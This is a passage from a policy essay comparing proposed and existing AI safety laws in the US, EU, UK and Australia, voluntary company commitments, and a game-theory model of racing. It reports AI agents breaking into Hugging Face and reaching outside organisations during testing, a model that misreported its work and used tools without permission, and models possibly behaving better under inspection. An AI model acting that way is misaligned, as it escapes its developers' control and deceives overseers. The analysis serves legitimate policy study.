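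Hashim and his co-authors judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it would let the regulator restrict automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing testing body, could require a company to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Clause 6 of ControlAI's UK draft would impose a similar limit, but CAISI could tighten or loosen its limit without a new law, or decline to use the power.

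A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors by themselves. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The two bills would work well together because this monitoring would help CAISI decide where to set a limit.

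The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation from OpenAI in July. The Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

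Trahan's FRONTIER Act depends more on the private verifiers, which its supporters see as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that favours such verifiers, said in a statement on the July version that freezing perfect rules in place won't work because the technology moves faster than law (Capitol Releases). He proposes a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. But ARI's coalition asked for binding, government-set standards as the minimum, and the revised bill falls short of that. Without a common standard, one verifier could pass a model that another would fail, and the government would struggle to explain to a court why it had blocked one company and not another.

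A form of licensing already exists in late 2026, which is a difficulty for conservatives who reject licensing on principle as an intrusion on private business. President Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April add up to a de facto licensing regime, and says that experts across the political spectrum agree. Hashim and his co-authors likewise describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's current approach. An informal system has no published standard and gives companies nowhere to appeal. A developer who will need Washington's approval either way may well be better off with a statute.

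None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the other two, like the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed, will lapse when the current Congress ends. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help because nearly all the bills' sponsors are Democrats, but Trump could still veto them. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of FRONTIER, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

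### Britain and Australia

Two UK parliamentary committees have asked for parts of the same system. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a single AI regulator. Britain has so far left AI mostly to the regulators of particular fields, such as medicines, broadcasting or finance. That works for a program that reads X-rays. But a general-purpose model that gives tax advice, reads X-rays and breaks into computers falls partly under several regulators, and none of them is responsible for assessing whether it could escape its developer's control.

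On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended in *Guardrails for Growth* a regulator with the power to halt models. Such a power is easier to set up than an approval regime because the regulator has no applications to process and acts only on the cases that worry it. But the regulator must find out about a dangerous model in time and have enough evidence to stop it.

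The UK has an advantage in the AI Security Institute, which already has experienced testers. The institute can currently examine models only with companies' consent, and it can't forbid a release. Giving it the power to halt models might make companies more guarded with it. The government could try to avoid this by leaving the testing with the institute and giving the decision to a separate regulator, but companies might still be guarded because they would know that the institute reported to the regulator.

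Australia set out six planned duties on 10 November. Under a duty, unlike an approval requirement, a developer can go ahead without permission and is held accountable later if it broke the rule. This is sensible when a court can remedy the harm with money, but much less reassuring for loss of control, after which there may be nobody able to pay. Australia also has few frontier developers, so its regulator would mostly deal with models that companies had already trained and used elsewhere.

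### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Aircraft certification is the most instructive example of how governments already approve complicated machines that can kill hundreds of people. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the US applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate. The two agree at the start which safety standards apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The manufacturer then has to do so, first through calculations and then through tests.

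Several parts of this carry over to AI. A prototype aircraft needs its own experimental certificate before it flies, and test flights must take place over open water or thinly populated areas. Requiring approval before a model is used internally would be similar, with a rule about the test environment. The certificate also sets operating limits, like the conditions on a model. Afterwards, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of the type. An AI regulator might find it easier to take a model out of use, because a company can switch off a model within minutes if it runs only in the company's own data centres.

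Aviation's standard of proof cannot be applied to advanced AI models. Under US guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers know roughly how often each part fails, so they can calculate the risk instead of flying a billion hours to check. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates to multiply together.

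That leaves the regulator counting test runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the regulator can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. If 30,000 agents each did one such task a day, a rate just under 0.3% would mean about 90 incidents a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way in tests as it does at work. Unlike an aircraft, a model might behave better when it is being inspected.

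General-purpose models are also hard to approve because customers think of new uses for them every day. An airliner only carries people and cargo between airports, so the FAA can list nearly everything that might go wrong. A regulator could certify that a model cannot do certain things, such as break into a defended network unaided, but not that it is safe for whatever people decide to do with it.

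Frequent updates would also make approval difficult. An airliner takes years to certify and may stay in production for decades, while some AI companies update their models monthly. A regulator could examine only what has changed in each update, as aviation regulators have done, but it might miss important changes. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down, and had made it more powerful during development without all the relevant FAA officials realising. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A regulator of AI would be wise to let developers make small updates freely but to compare each one with the last fully examined version, so that small changes do not add up to a large one that nobody has tested.

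### Capture, staff and delay

The 737 MAX is also a warning about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Private verifiers of AI would be in a similar position if developers chose and paid them. A verifier known for rejecting models would soon run short of clients. The July FRONTIER Act would have had the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors were still independent. Having the regulator assign verifiers to companies would be more effective, because verifiers could not win business by being lenient.

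Companies can also try to shape the rules before any regulator exists. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic's chief executive had said in June that government should block dangerous AI, so the leak is a reason to read a company's draft bills more closely than its essays.

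Politicians also apply pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, block a release. A president could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. Publishing the evaluators' findings with each decision, with the dangerous details removed, would let everyone see when a secretary had overruled the experts, though it would not prevent such misuse.

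The shortage of expert staff is easier to quantify. Suppose six developers each update a model monthly, and a full examination takes one team six weeks. Examining all 72 versions a year would take 432 team-weeks, or nine teams with almost no slack. If only two versions per developer needed a full examination each year and the other 60 got a week each, the total would drop to 132 team-weeks, or three teams. Six weeks may be optimistic, given that METR's team spent 11 weeks on a single question about one company. Still, a fee on developers could pay for a few dozen specialists at market salaries, and it would be tiny relative to what those companies spend.

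The Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the July bill gives a different reason for relying on private verifiers: the government can't run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The lack of tests is a good reason to have several groups work on the problem, and METR and similar organisations currently depend on whatever access they can negotiate. But private verifiers don't have the tests either, so this is a weak argument for leaving the government out.

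One way around the problem is to start testing before deciding what a licence should require. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took roughly this approach in a 2025 bill. It would have required government testing of advanced systems before they reached the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The U.S. Senate text also provided for a later plan on certification and licensing that would draw on the test results.

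Delays in reviewing models and in bringing the law into force can both do harm. While a regulator examines a model that is good at finding security flaws, the people who defend hospital networks cannot use it. The regulator could give them early access on conditions, as some companies already do. The law itself may cause a longer delay, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider this the Act's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but would need to know which model to stop. Congress could set an earlier start for the duties to register, report incidents and admit evaluators, because none of them depends on finished safety standards.

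## What do the binding laws already in force require?

Frontier developers already have binding duties in the European Union and California, and New York will add its own on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require a company to assess the dangers itself, tell the public or a regulator what it found, and report serious incidents. None of them requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model. The EU's law is the strictest because it also lets a regulator take a model off the market.

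### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the developer of such a model must:

- test it with up-to-date methods, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
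- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers

The Act treats loss of human control as one of these risks. *Recital 110*, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the Act, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

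The laboratory in the earlier example plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to build a better assistant for programmers. If it meant to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run would pass the threshold. It would then test the model itself, write up the results and release the model without waiting for an answer.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice gives more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers systemic risk. Its signatories commit to setting criteria in advance for which risks they would accept, then testing the model against those criteria and deciding whether to go ahead with development,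 release or use.

Companies can choose not to sign, but they still have to meet the duties and convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

The Code's main weakness is that each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer eager to release a model can set criteria the model will meet. A fixed legal limit would be arbitrary for now, because there is no agreed measure of loss-of-control risk. The Code's strictness therefore depends on how willing the Commission is to challenge a company's criteria.

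### What the Commission can do about a breach

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, ask for changes and impose fines. Of these powers, evaluation matters most for loss of control, because it lets the AI Office test a model itself instead of relying on what the company reports. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

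*Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, contains the strongest powers. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, but this request need only be "necessary and appropriate". Under the literal text, the Commission needs more evidence to ask for a better safeguard than to ask for a recall. A court would probably correct this imbalance by requiring any recall to be proportionate.

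The Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Even a recall would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

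### The first test of the EU's powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a journalist asked whether the Act was any use against incidents like those involving OpenAI's agents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

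The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. One subject of the requests was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

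By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, so it had not fined them over the incidents. Proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, and another article exempts the research itself, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. On a plain reading, the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside the definition.

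The Commission has some good arguments. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 110 refers to risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses such a model for its own research may therefore have placed it on the market in the legal sense. But a model in a closed test is hardly in use yet. A better argument might be that both companies sell other systemic-risk models in the EU, and that the escapes revealed poor risk assessment for those models too.

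OpenAI could also object that its agents entered Hugging Face in July, when the duties applied but the power to impose fines did not.

If the exemption protects the companies, the EU's rules will be weakest before release, when a developer may first lose control of a model. The EU could fix this by amending the Act to cover any general-purpose model above the compute threshold from the start of its training. That would hardly affect university research, which rarely uses so much computing power.

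The AI Office also needs to hear about incidents promptly. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news service Yicai).

Staffing is another constraint. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

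### Narrow systems under the EU Act

Outside its rules on general-purpose models, the EU Act sorts AI by use, not by how narrow or capable a system is. It bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes few duties on most other narrow AI, so a spam filter or a program that forecasts crop yields can go on sale without special tests. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

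The high-risk category includes software for recruitment, employee evaluation, access to education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in medical devices and machinery, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, must manage the quality of its training data, document how it works, and make sure that people can oversee it. These duties apply because a biased program can unfairly deny thousands of people a job, even though it has no prospect of escaping human control. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes that a program with a purely narrow or administrative task can fall outside the category. A program that only sorts applications by date might be exempt.

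Those duties have not started yet. In July, the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the duties for recruitment software and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators hurried to pass the package so that the new dates would apply before the old deadline of 2 August. The package entered into force six days before that deadline.

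The delay does not affect the rules on general-purpose models. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Narrow tools can therefore be illegal in the EU even if they are nothing like superintelligence.

The EU's approach is useful evidence for people who want to ban superintelligence and leave narrower AI free to develop. A law against superintelligence could exempt a recruitment program entirely, because a separate law can deal with discrimination. But such an exemption probably wouldn't spare a company that sells narrow AI in the EU much paperwork.

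### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk and how it protects the model from theft. The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the model's release.

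SB 53 treats a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that escaped and copied a company's files would not meet this standard unless the copying could plausibly lead to harm on that scale.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more clearly than EU law does. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to make the company stop that use.

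The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, which does not seem to have injured anyone. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. The exclusion might not apply to OpenAI, because it was testing its models' hacking skills, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the models had deceived anyone.

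SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns. Other employees, such as salespeople, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the Attorney General enforces SB 53. Penalties go up to $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so it would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

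Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier, stricter proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain systems. Without mandatory audits, the state depends largely on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers. The public will see only part of what the state receives, because the Office of Emergency Services will publish incident information in an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

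### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

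The most important change was the removal of a rule, in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, the final Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and puts lighter duties on smaller frontier developers, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026).

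New York's Act is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must file a statement disclosing their owners. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). This power might let New York respond to faster AI research without waiting for its legislature, but the office could not use it to create an approval regime that the Act does not authorise.

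The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, although Hochul's office announced in December 2025 that it would be up to $3 million for repeat violations. The June 2025 bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

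### What each law can stop

| Law | Can it stop training? | Can it stop a release? | Does it name loss of human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not directly. The Commission can ask for measures against risks from development, but the research exemption may prevent this. | Yes. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a developer does not need approval first. | Yes, in Recital 110 and the Code of Practice |
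| California SB 53 | No | No, though a large developer must follow its own published framework | Yes, if the result could be mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | No, with the same qualification as in California | Yes, in wording taken from California |

All three laws recognise the danger that worries supporters of a ban, but none clearly empowers officials to prevent it. If a whistleblower told California officials that a company was training a model it could not control, the state could not use SB 53 to halt the training. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company had violated its own framework or lied about the risk. The European Commission could do more, but only if its lawyers could show that the research exemption did not apply.

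### Should federal law override the states?

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. To block a state law, the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it.

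Supporters of an override argue that a company selling the same model in every state should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The argument has some force for AI law in general. Colorado, for example, passed a law on discrimination by high-risk systems, while Utah and Texas chose more limited measures (Alston & Bird, 2026). The argument is much less convincing for frontier safety, because New York rewrote its Act to resemble California's, so a large developer can use most of the same framework in both states.

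California has accepted the case for uniform rules within its borders. SB 53 overrides local rules on frontier developers adopted after 1 January 2025, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. But California replaced those rules with a state law, whereas if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing frontier rules of its own, the United States would lose its main binding duties on catastrophic AI risk.

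The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in force. Developers would still face some duplication, but Congress could remove most of it by letting them file one framework and one incident report to cover all states. A full override would be easier to justify if the federal law also included a power to stop dangerous training, which neither state has.

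## What does a law add to companies' voluntary commitments?

The case for binding rules assumes that AI companies will not restrain themselves unless the law requires it. The best evidence on this is their record on voluntary commitments, which the leading developers have been making since 2023. The first deadline in the newest set is 31 December 2026.

### From the 2023 promises to company frameworks

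In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

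At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to decide what level of risk they would consider intolerable, to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. On paper this is a conditional ban, but each company decides when it applies.

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking ability. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level, which triggered stricter rules, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). OpenAI then expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter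 security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The voluntary framework therefore changed how OpenAI handled a model before release, the stage that the laws now in force cover least well.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so the Accord covers models already on sale.

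Most of the accord's text came from the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, and circulated a draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

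The Accord asks developers of frontier models for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
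- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people

The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is the least firm, because each company "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

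The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31, give her little access and still meet the deadline for hiring one. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own standards. If so, an auditor could confirm that a weak control was working as intended. None of the four layers limits what a company may build.

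The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A broken promise still carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. Investors can sue a listed company that misled them about its safety controls, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to sell shares to the public. But both kinds of lawsuit depend on a false statement, and a company that openly announced it was dropping its auditor would have deceived nobody.

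### Do companies keep their promises?

The most thorough study of the 2023 promises found mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

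| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

Companies did best on promises they could keep with little sacrifice. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps promote them. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the Accord. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government.

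These scores measure what companies disclosed more than what they did. A company that guarded its models well but didn't say so, perhaps for good reason, would score zero for security. Other scores are too high. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they didn't make any. The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

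OpenAI scored highest, but one of the five indicators it missed was "Empower trust and safety teams". In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company can score well overall and still fail on the indicator that later proves important.

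In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies. The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The institute campaigns for much stricter rules, so a sceptic may distrust its choice of questions, but a low grade for planning is consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that nobody has a reliable method for controlling more capable systems.

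In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a safety report only some weeks later. Google said it had honoured its commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The policy's third version, from February 2026, no longer makes that promise unconditionally. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The same version added regular public risk reports, which METR and others can now check. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system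 without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Both companies may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But they also conceded much of the case for a law when they revised their commitments to make their own restraint depend on what their competitors do.

### The model OpenAI did not release

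The best evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted to develop its models safely both for its own use and for its customers, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

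OpenAI has paused at other times too. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and isolated its test environments, Fortune reported. In August it paused some further work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). So a leading developer has held back while its closest rival carried on, which should not happen if the simplest version of the argument for a law is right.

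How much this proves depends on how much OpenAI gave up. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody has yet seen a company hold back a model that was safe enough to sell but too dangerous to use for its own research, or accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. US law also gave no one outside OpenAI the power to require the decision, so if its executives had overruled Jain, customers would have got the model in October.

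### Why two developers might race anyway

Game theory gives a simple model of the problem. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between restraint, where people approve every stage of AI research, and racing, where AI runs the research alone. The numbers are invented and represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster. A's result is listed first.

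| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 1 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 5 each, though they would get 10 each if both held back. Exchanging promises doesn't change this, because each still gains by breaking its own.

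Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 5 on any developer that races. Racing alone brings 7 instead of 12, and racing together brings nothing. Restraint is then better whatever the other developer does, so both choose it and get 10 each. Neither pays the penalty, and both are better off than before the law.

With a smaller penalty of 3, racing against a restrained rival brings 9, which is worse than the 10 from holding back. But racing against another racer brings 2, which is still better than the 1 from holding back. Each developer will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. Promises can then help, particularly if an outside auditor confirms that the rival is keeping its promise. Bad publicity can also act as a small penalty, so the Accord could do some good even without fines.

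Because some violations may go undetected, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection has to exceed 4, the largest gain from racing. If a regulator catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 8. If each unit were worth a billion dollars, California's maximum fine of $1 million would equal a thousandth of a unit, and the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would equal less than one unit. The EU's power to withdraw a model could matter much more, because it removes part of the prize.

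The game assumes that the developers choose once, at the same moment, care only about their own results and face the same numbers. Real developers choose again every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but races in every later round once either has raced. The first to race gains 2 immediately and loses 5 in each later round. If the probability of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Holding back is then at least as good as racing when 5*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) is at least 2, which requires *d* to be at least 2/7, or about 29%. With these numbers, two developers could both keep holding back without any law.

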